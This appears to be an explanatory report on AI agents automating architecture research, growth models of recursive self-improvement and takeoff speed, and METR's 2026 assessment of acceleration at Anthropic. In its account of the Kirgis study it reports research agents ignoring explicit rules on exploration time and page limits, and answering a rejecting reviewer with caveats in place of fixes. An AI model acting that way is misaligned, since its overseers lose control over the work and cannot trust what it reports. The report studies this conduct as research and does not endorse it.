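The researchers call these interventions strategic because the agent chose every experiment and wrote all the new code, but three of the interventions still shaped the research itself. The agent eventually adapted all five suggested directions. The permission to read papers and change code had the clearest effect. With the same underlying model, the share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%. The size of the gains did not rise. Excluding the first large gain, a successful change gained an average of 0.29 points before the new rules and 0.19 after them.

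### Research questions that have no automatic score

Autoresearch and the Dublin project gave the agent a number to improve. Much research starts without one, and the researcher has to decide which experiment would settle a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not have read their findings. They gave an agent each paper's central question and asked the paper's original authors to grade its answer.

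One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble those a model trained on. Neither was about architecture. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPU time and $3,000 for its own model calls.

The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing GPU machines and produced finished papers. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The graders found the choice of data poorly justified and the conclusions unsupported. For the second paper, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

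The agents started well, with ideas that resembled the original authors' early approaches, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. On the first question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the second, it rejected six approaches in 14 hours and tried no new ones in the remaining 110. An AI reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over. They also ignored explicit rules about exploration time and page limits, and spent less than half of the money budgeted for model calls.

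In architecture research, the mistake most likely to lose a design whose gain depends on scale is rejecting it after a small test.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. It found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence is still thin because it rests on two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest models, partly because Anthropic restricts what Claude Fable 5 will do in advanced AI research. They also do not know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open questions rather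 than on steadily improving a score. Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding work as a sign of progress towards self-improvement.

### Do agents only recombine known parts?

One explanation for the modest results is that language models recombine existing ideas. Nearly all of the Dublin agent's successful ideas had published precedents, and Safdar and Saadeldin compare the agent to a well-read research assistant. AIRA-Compose's designs are Transformers or mixtures of Transformer and Mamba layers, and the AIRA-Design agents did slightly worse than people when asked for new attention mechanisms. Most of the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs came from its library of papers or its own earlier experiments.

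Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, set up 16 simulated laboratories to search for neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve the equations of physics. In each laboratory, one language model proposed designs and another reviewed those of other laboratories. In 4,817 planning decisions, the model chose to combine existing families of network 99.8% of the time, partly because its instructions told it to preserve diversity. It also had just five kinds of block to choose from, so it could only recombine them.

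When Loo and Braga-Neto replaced the language models with simple fixed rules, accuracy was statistically the same on all five problems, and the search took between a quarter and half as long. They say the language models produced more varied and leaner designs, but the rules found smaller networks on three of the five problems. They used a small open model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, so stronger models might help more.

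However, recombination doesn't seriously limit how large a discovery can be. Attention had existed for about three years when Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent network around it to make the Transformer. The gain came from choosing which known part to keep and training the result at a scale where it worked. An agent that only recombines known parts could in principle have done the same.

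### Or do workflow and compute hold them back?

Safdar and Saadeldin prefer a second explanation, that the working rules mattered at least as much as the agent's ability. The jump in code changes supports this, but they had also given the agent access to papers and asked it for bolder ideas at the same time, so they can't say which of these caused the jump.

Compute matters too. In the AgentNAS project, Jeong and colleagues spent between $14 and $102 on each of a dozen tasks, and GPU time cost more than the language model on all but one. In *AIRA_2* (2026), agents using Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro raised their average percentile rank on machine-learning problems from 59.9 after three hours to 76.0 after 72.

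But the same experiment shows that the model's ability matters. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and the same software, the agents reached 71.7 after three hours and 81.5 after 24 hours, which was higher than the older model's score after 72 hours. They then improved more slowly, reaching 83.1 after 72 hours.

A shortage of resources is less likely to explain the shortcomings of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, because the Claude agents left money unspent and could have started again at any time. After the pilot runs, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' instructions and tools, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems.

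The two explanations probably apply to different parts of the work. Where a quick and reliable score exists, more compute and a better search rule give better designs, and the agent's judgement matters less. Deciding that a disappointing idea deserves a bigger test takes judgement, and the agents failed at this with two different models and two sets of software. A controlled experiment would need to test several workflows and several models on the same architecture problem, with repeated runs of each.

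Organising agents into a team hasn't yet produced a large gain either. The linear-attention search by Liu and colleagues led to only a small improvement.

### Agent-found designs in released models

None of the projects described here put an architecture found by an agent into a released frontier model. The largest networks in AIRA-Compose have 3 billion weights, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A developer would have to pay for tests at intermediate sizes before risking a full training run on such a design.

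Developers have disclosed other uses of AI in model building that did not involve a new architecture. Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve had found a faster low-level routine for training Gemini. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks.

Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page document OpenAI published on the model's safety and abilities does not mention Sol's part in training Luna. Outsiders who relied on that document would not have known Sol was involved. An agent's contribution to an architecture could also go unmentioned, so a developer's silence is weak evidence that people designed every part of a model.

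## Whether one better architecture could set off ever faster progress

Suppose a search found an architecture with a compute-equivalent gain of 10. If efficiency triples in an ordinary year, the architecture's developer would gain about two years of progress at once. Progress would keep accelerating after that only if the better models sped up the search for the next improvement enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding it.

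### A step and a change of rate

The table compares a single tenfold gain with a lasting change in the speed of progress. The numbers are training efficiency, set to 1 just before the discovery.

| Years since the discovery | Ordinary trend | Tenfold gain, then the ordinary trend | No gain, but twice the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 270 | 729 |
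| 4 | 81 | 810 | 6,561 |

The tenfold gain puts the developer 2.1 years ahead of the old trend, and the lead stays that size. Doubling the growth rate instead adds a year to the lead every year. The two are easy to confuse early on. Someone who compared models from just before the discovery with models from a year later would see a 30-fold rise with the tenfold gain and a ninefold rise with the doubled growth rate, and might conclude that the single gain was the greater acceleration. The dispute over Anthropic's jump in 2026 involves a similar ambiguity. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump might reflect an unusually large training run.

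In a more extreme case, the growth rate keeps rising because each system helps to build a better successor. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves the term recursive self-improvement for gains that continue across a sequence of systems. NASNet's search doesn't meet this standard, because the image networks it produced played no part in designing later ones. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that some systems have improved how they produce later improvements, but only in limited settings, and that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

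### Yudkowsky, Christiano and Byrnes on sudden progress

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed the question using k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads to. The reaction dies down when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. The first reactor, in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

For AI research, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. With k = 0.5, a gain of 10 units leads to another 5, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. With k = 1.1, the same gain leads to 11, then 12.1, and the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above 1, progress resembles the steady growth of the world economy. If k is far above 1 and each round is quick,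 the result is an "intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky also considers the objection that big gains happen only once. Humans may have pulled ahead of chimpanzees by crossing a threshold, such as language, that nobody can cross again. He replies that every discovery is a one-time gain, since "you cannot invent the steam engine twice", and that this gives no reason to expect discoveries to run out at any particular point. He concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such a claim. He also thinks that running an unchanged AI design on far more hardware could push k from below 1 to above 1, because extra hardware raises the return on every later improvement. A more efficient architecture acts much like extra hardware, so it might do the same. Yudkowsky sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

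In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) expects a more gradual course. His main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would already transform the world, which leaves less room for a sudden jump. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines takeoff as slow if the economy doubles over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it doubles within any single year.

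The Transformer's history partly fits his argument, since recurrent translation models with attention came first and already beat those without it. AI Impacts' finding that large, robust jumps are rare also supports it. But a design that outperforms others only at scales nobody has tried could give little warning, because its early versions would perform poorly.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revisits a scenario often discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) argues that large language models will plateau, so the breakthrough would have to come from a different kind of AI. Byrnes studies the human brain as a possible guide to it.

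The brain offers some evidence that far more efficient designs exist. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times as many as training GPT-3. They assume that training an AI able to automate AI research would take 10<sup>28</sup>. A design that learned as efficiently as the brain would then need 10,000 times fewer operations, equal to more than eight years of ordinary progress. They allow for a gain of anywhere from 100 to a million times, and a single discovery might achieve only part of it.

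Christiano and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how useful the partial versions that come before the breakthrough will be. If they are useful, the developer's rivals will have them too, and each step will be smaller. If they are nearly useless, one team could make most of the progress alone.

### A growth model

Economists describe the feedback with an equation for the rate at which efficiency rises:

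dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> · R<sup>λ</sup>

- A is algorithmic efficiency, which a tenfold architecture gain multiplies by ten.
- R is research effort.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling R multiplies progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>, and λ is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises.

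Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R<sup>λ</sup>/A<sup>β</sup>. If a fixed number of people do the research and β = 1, a tenfold rise in A cuts the growth rate to a tenth of its previous value.

But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient algorithms let the same chips do more research, and the model assumes that R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate becomes A<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with A only if λ > β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

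The table shows the effect of a tenfold gain with β = 1. In each row, efficiency was tripling every year just before the discovery.

| Who does the research | r | Growth rate after the gain, relative to before | Time for efficiency to double | Years of research saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | | 0.1 | 7.6 → 76 months | 8.2 |
| AI, λ = 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7.6 → 15 months | 3.0 |
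| AI, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.6 → 7.6 months | 2.1 |
| AI, λ = 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 7.6 → 4.8 months | 1.7 |

The last column gives the time the same research effort would have needed to reach a tenfold gain without the discovery. In this model, the growth rate depends only on how high A is, so the discovery moves the developer forward along the path it was already on. With r = 1.2, progress would have accelerated without the new architecture too, but 1.7 years later. With r = 0.7, progress keeps slowing down even after a very large discovery.

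One architecture could therefore set off an acceleration only by changing something else in the equation. It might make models capable enough to take over the research, which would move a developer from the first row of the table to one of the others. This would be the largest effect, and it depends more on what the models can do at the new level than on the size of the gain. A new architecture might also allow easy follow-up improvements that the old one didn't, which would lower β for a while. The Transformer offers only modest support for this, since most later changes to its design saved less than a factor of two.

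Under this equation with r = 1.2, efficiency would reach infinity 2.9 years after the discovery, so a realistic model needs a ceiling.

### Estimates of r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought, tried to measure r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Their r includes the effect of limited compute, so growth speeds up if r is above 1.

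Their best data came from Epoch AI's study of computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the researcher population. They then adjusted this figure for the differences between the period studied and a future in which AI does the research with a fixed supply of chips.

| Adjustment | Reason | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
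| × 2 | efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| × 1.45 | techniques applied after the main training run help too | 4 |
| × 0.75 | compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| × 9/16 | researchers can't exploit new, larger scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| − 0.5 | improvements become harder to find over time | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the doubling in the second row. Davidson and Houlden based it on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested about 2.5. With the rest of their calculation unchanged, a factor of 1.7 gives an r of about 1.0, and 2.5 gives 1.5. Without this adjustment, r would be about 0.6.

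They express the uncertainty as a range from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that distribution lies above 1, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. The estimate is a careful summary of their judgement, but it adds no evidence beyond the chain of adjustments.

The size of the acceleration also depends on λ and β separately. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, a tenfold gain would raise the later growth rate by only about 12%. At the low end of their range for r, the growth rate would fall to about a third, and at the high end it would rise by about 65%.

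Researchers simulated AI progress after the point where AI could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that software progress would immediately become between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They assumed that software could improve at most between a million-fold and 10<sup>16</sup>-fold from the starting point. In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of overall AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did.

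Much of this speed comes from the sudden supply of AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so an eightfold speed-up in software would give four years of overall progress in the first year, even if r were exactly 1 and progress didn't accelerate further. They say their model leaves out radical paradigm shifts, the kind of discovery Byrnes has in mind. They think fitting 30 years of progress into one year would take either such a shift or enormous efficiency gains.

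### Chips as a limit

Researchers need chips as well as ideas. If AI labour becomes abundant while the number of chips stays fixed, the researchers will be waiting for experiments to finish. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a formula in which research progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Ten times as much labour then gives 10<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 3.5 times, as much progress. A note on Anthropic's researchers from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes its author's guess that overall research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's formula gives nearly the same speedup, 3.5<sup>0.55</sup> = 1.99.

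This raises the threshold for acceleration. With fixed chips, research effort rises only as A<sup>0.55</sup>, so the growth rate becomes A<sup>0.55λ−β</sup>. The growth rate rises with A only if λ/β exceeds 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In the earlier example with λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a tenfold gain would now cut the growth rate to 46% of its old value instead of multiplying it by 1.6. Davidson and Houlden's definition of r already includes a similar exponent, 0.5, so their r of 1.2 should be compared with 1, which is equivalent to comparing a λ/β of 2.4 with a threshold of 2.

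Both formulas assume that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. Yudkowsky gives an example of how badly that assumption can fail. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work. The first hot dog also takes one unit, and each one after that takes one unit more than the last. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 in all. If a machine makes the buns so that they take no work, the 54 units still aren't enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. If labour is like the buns and large experiments are like the hot dogs, a huge supply of AI researchers could achieve very little.

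The main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a tenfold gain in A lets the same chips run 10<sup>φ</sup> times as many useful experiments. Research effort then rises as A<sup>0.55+0.45φ</sup>. If φ = 1, the threshold for λ/β falls back to 1, and if φ = 0.5, it is about 1.3. So the disagreement over compute is largely about the value of φ.

The right value of φ depends on the kind of experiment. Testing a faster training method on a small model takes less compute as training becomes more efficient. But Davidson and Houlden point out that developers have gained compute for years without being able to run more experiments at the size of their best models, because those models have grown too. An architecture whose benefits depend on scale may need these large tests, so φ is probably lower for architecture research than for most other work on algorithms.

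*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) finds that experts disagree sharply on whether limited compute would block the feedback loop. A direct test would give research teams different, randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Only AI developers have the chips and staff to do this at a realistic scale.

### What Cunningham and colleagues found

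Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, tried to measure how close AI development is to the threshold. They call the process self-sustaining if AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. In their model, this happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

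1. The return to research effort, which is λ/β under another name. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been tripling each year, so the ratio is 1.
2. The proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single capability score per model that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed in 2025. They found almost no direct evidence for this number.
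3. The rise in ECI as efficiency improves, which they put at 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of A. A tenfold gain is therefore worth about 15 points.

The threshold is then 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

For comparison, they used Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, estimates of AI's effect on engineers' productivity were not conclusively above zero. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, well below the threshold. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

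A tenfold architecture gain would add nearly as many points as that whole period did. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the gain would raise effort 3.7-fold, but it would also make the next improvements harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate would fall to 37% of its old value.

Two changes to the inputs would move this result in opposite directions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only the labour part of research. If Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 is right, a fourfold rise in labour productivity would raise overall research output only 2.1-fold, or about 5% a point. But Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would double the return to research effort and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The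 calculation therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold AI development is on.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a METR (2026) note about the July version of the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

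### Why an acceleration might stop

Even a self-sustaining acceleration can be temporary if AI improves only some of the algorithms a model depends on. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training has two steps that each take 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. However much that step improves, the overall gain can never reach 2-fold, because the other step still takes 50 units.

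They expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to test, such as faster routines for running a finished model, and less with architectures, which take a lot. The record so far fits this. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel went into the training of Google's Gemini models, while none of the architecture searches has produced a design for a released frontier model. But a kernel running at 50% of a chip's full speed can get at most twice as fast, and architecture has no such obvious limit.

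Agents also run out of easy improvements. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could keep speeding up training at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' progress curve came from a single run, so the exact point where it levels off is uncertain.

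Some algorithmic improvements help more when training uses more compute, which is a separate obstacle to speeding up progress on fixed chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer buys more chips. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured progress in efficiency came from scaling up a handful of these scale-dependent changes. If so, the historical record overstates what better algorithms could achieve without more compute.

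Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found so many designs that work best at large scale because growing budgets made such designs worth looking for. Researchers or AI systems with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for designs that use those chips better, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Those designs would also be easier to test, since their advantage would not depend on a training run larger than the developer could afford.

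## METR's 2026 measurement of acceleration at Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues had to use public scores and staff surveys to estimate how much AI helps AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on Anthropic's own records. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This is a measure of overall progress, to which architecture is only one contributor, so it provides little evidence about any particular design. It does show how long an acceleration inside a laboratory can go on before a figure for it is published.

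### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, Anthropic gave them:

- measurements from the main training run and from the reinforcement learning that follows it;
- the amount of compute spent on each kind of training;
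- benchmark scores for models it had not released;
- its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work;
- forecasts of how a future model would perform;
- interviews with staff.

METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica adds that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so they depended on the data and people that Anthropic made available. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

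The most important unreleased models are the three METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders could not have included these models in their own estimates.

### Estimating the change of pace

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR measures the pace of progress as the number of points newer models add per year, and calculates acceleration by dividing the later pace by the earlier one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

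Such a ratio is sensitive to a few scores at either end. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 in October 2023, 120 in October 2025 and 139 in October 2026. The pace rises from 10 points a year to 19. The table shows how the ratio changes when one score changes by a few points.

| Invented scores | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| Latest model 3 points lower | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
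| Earliest model 4 points lower | 12 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Earliest model 4 points higher | 8 | 19 | 2.4 |

Fitting lines through many models' scores makes any single score matter less, but researchers still have to choose where each line starts and which benchmarks count. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly triple the pace, depending on how its researchers analysed the benchmarks.

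The factor fell to 1.4 when METR's researchers included models from other developers. AI may have sped up Anthropic more than its rivals. Or Anthropic may have progressed slowly at first and later caught up, in which case its own record exaggerates the change. METR's summary lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

The other difficulty is telling faster growth from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could argue for one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and no other change in pace. As with the tenfold gain and the doubled growth rate, the two look alike at first. If the old pace was 10 points a year, scores would rise 10 points in six months with an extra jump of 5 points, and 9.5 points with a lasting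 pace of 19 points a year. After a year the rises would be 15 and 19, so only later models could show the difference. The scores of the later Models 2, 3 and 4 made a single jump a poor explanation. They also account for the gap between METR's 1.9 and the 1.7 in the system card that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

METR based its overall judgement of "about twice" on more than AECI. It compared the pace of progress in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The team had expected a smaller speedup, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. Team members still disagreed at the end, though most of those who worked on the project accepted the doubling.

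The judgement applies to tasks with clear answers that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that progress on messier work, where success is harder to define, may not have sped up as much (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The figure could also be too low, because some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently and AECI has at times understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

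### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her first step separates better methods from bigger training runs. If methods supply a share s of ordinary progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods must supply all of the extra progress. Their rate has to rise by a factor of

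1 + 1/s

The factor is 3 if s is one half, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Her second step separates labour from experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, it would take about 3.5 to 7.4 times as much.

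The last step accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. At a faster pace, the easy improvements run out sooner while the human workforce grows only as fast as before, so AI's help must keep increasing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10, and stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower.

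The estimates of Cunningham and colleagues indicate how fast AI's help would have to increase. In their data, efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. If efficiency now grows three times as fast, it rises 27-fold a year, and research effort must do the same. The usual growth in staff and compute supplies a factor of 3, so AI must supply a further factor of 9 every year. That is demanding, and an acceleration that began with a burst of help from new models could fade if later models add less.

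METR's researchers looked at algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of such a limit in the next 12 months. But their view of these limits changed several times as they received more detail, and they were not confident in the result. Cotra draws the more alarming conclusion that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends heavily on the acceleration compounding, and METR's data show a change in pace but cannot yet show that the pace keeps rising.

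### Twelve times as productive?

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People had put little effort into them, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Similarly, a researcher who spends half the working day writing code, and writes it 12 times as fast with AI, gets only about 1.8 times as much work done.

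METR had already found such answers difficult to interpret. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked 3 times as fast but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. A person can do more tasks in a day and still add little value if the extra tasks were not worth doing before.

Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reads the claim strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its current AI tools and having no AI but employees who do four hours of work in every hour, meetings and thinking included. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. METR's measurement doesn't settle whether the staff were right in either case, because Cotra's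 calculation depends on the assumed roles of labour and compute. But it makes large gains harder to dismiss than they were when the polls were the only evidence.

Anthropic also had a less subjective signal, the amount of code its staff merged. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagreed with him.

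### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's researchers were confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, so they ruled that out as the cause of the acceleration. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told them that AI mostly worked as an assistant and seldom contributed entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI.

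Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) disputes the 80% figure. Training compute is used to train the models themselves, while research compute is used to run the experiments that show which ideas work. Research compute could have grown faster even if training compute did not. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase it, and he uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate by how much.

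Suppose AI makes researchers 4 times as productive. With research compute unchanged, progress is 4<sup>0.55</sup> = 2.1 times as fast. An extra chip is also worth 2.1 times as much as before, because researchers have many more ideas to test. If the price of chips stays the same, the company should keep adding them until an extra one is worth no more than it was originally. That happens when research compute has also risen fourfold, and progress is then 4<sup>0.55</sup> × 4<sup>0.45</sup> = 4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from more productive researchers and 45% from added chips. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with the remaining 20% for everything else.

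Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, includes a supporting remark from a researcher whom METR interviewed, who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". According to the summary, Tadepalli concedes that a constant price for chips is probably unrealistic, since a developer has to buy more chips or take them away from training and customers.

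The concession matters a great deal. The table repeats the calculation with a price that rises each time research compute doubles, assuming that each unit of progress is worth the same to the company at any speed.

| Price rise with each doubling of research compute | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.0-fold | 44% |
| 15% | 2.8-fold | 50% |
| 50% | 2.0-fold | 57% |
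| 100% | 1.6-fold | 62% |
| no more compute available at any price | none | 80% |

AI's share falls below half only if the price rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. A steeper rise seems plausible because developers were competing for chips. Tadepalli's general point still holds, because some of the 80% is due to research compute unless Anthropic could get no more of it.

Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's model, Anthropic adds chips because AI has made its researchers more productive. Neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips would exist without AI, so by that standard AI caused the whole gain from both. His split between ideas and chips is more useful for predicting what comes next. If nearly half of the speed-up needs additional chips, limiting research compute would reduce it, and Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulating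 compute in this way. Much of the dispute would be settled if Anthropic published how much its research compute grew during the year.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had defined in advance what it would count as a dramatic acceleration. Cotra describes the definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, in the version that took effect in July 2026. Two conditions must hold:

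1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold is progress at twice the speed, or two years of progress in one. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, writing the day after METR's report appeared, thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

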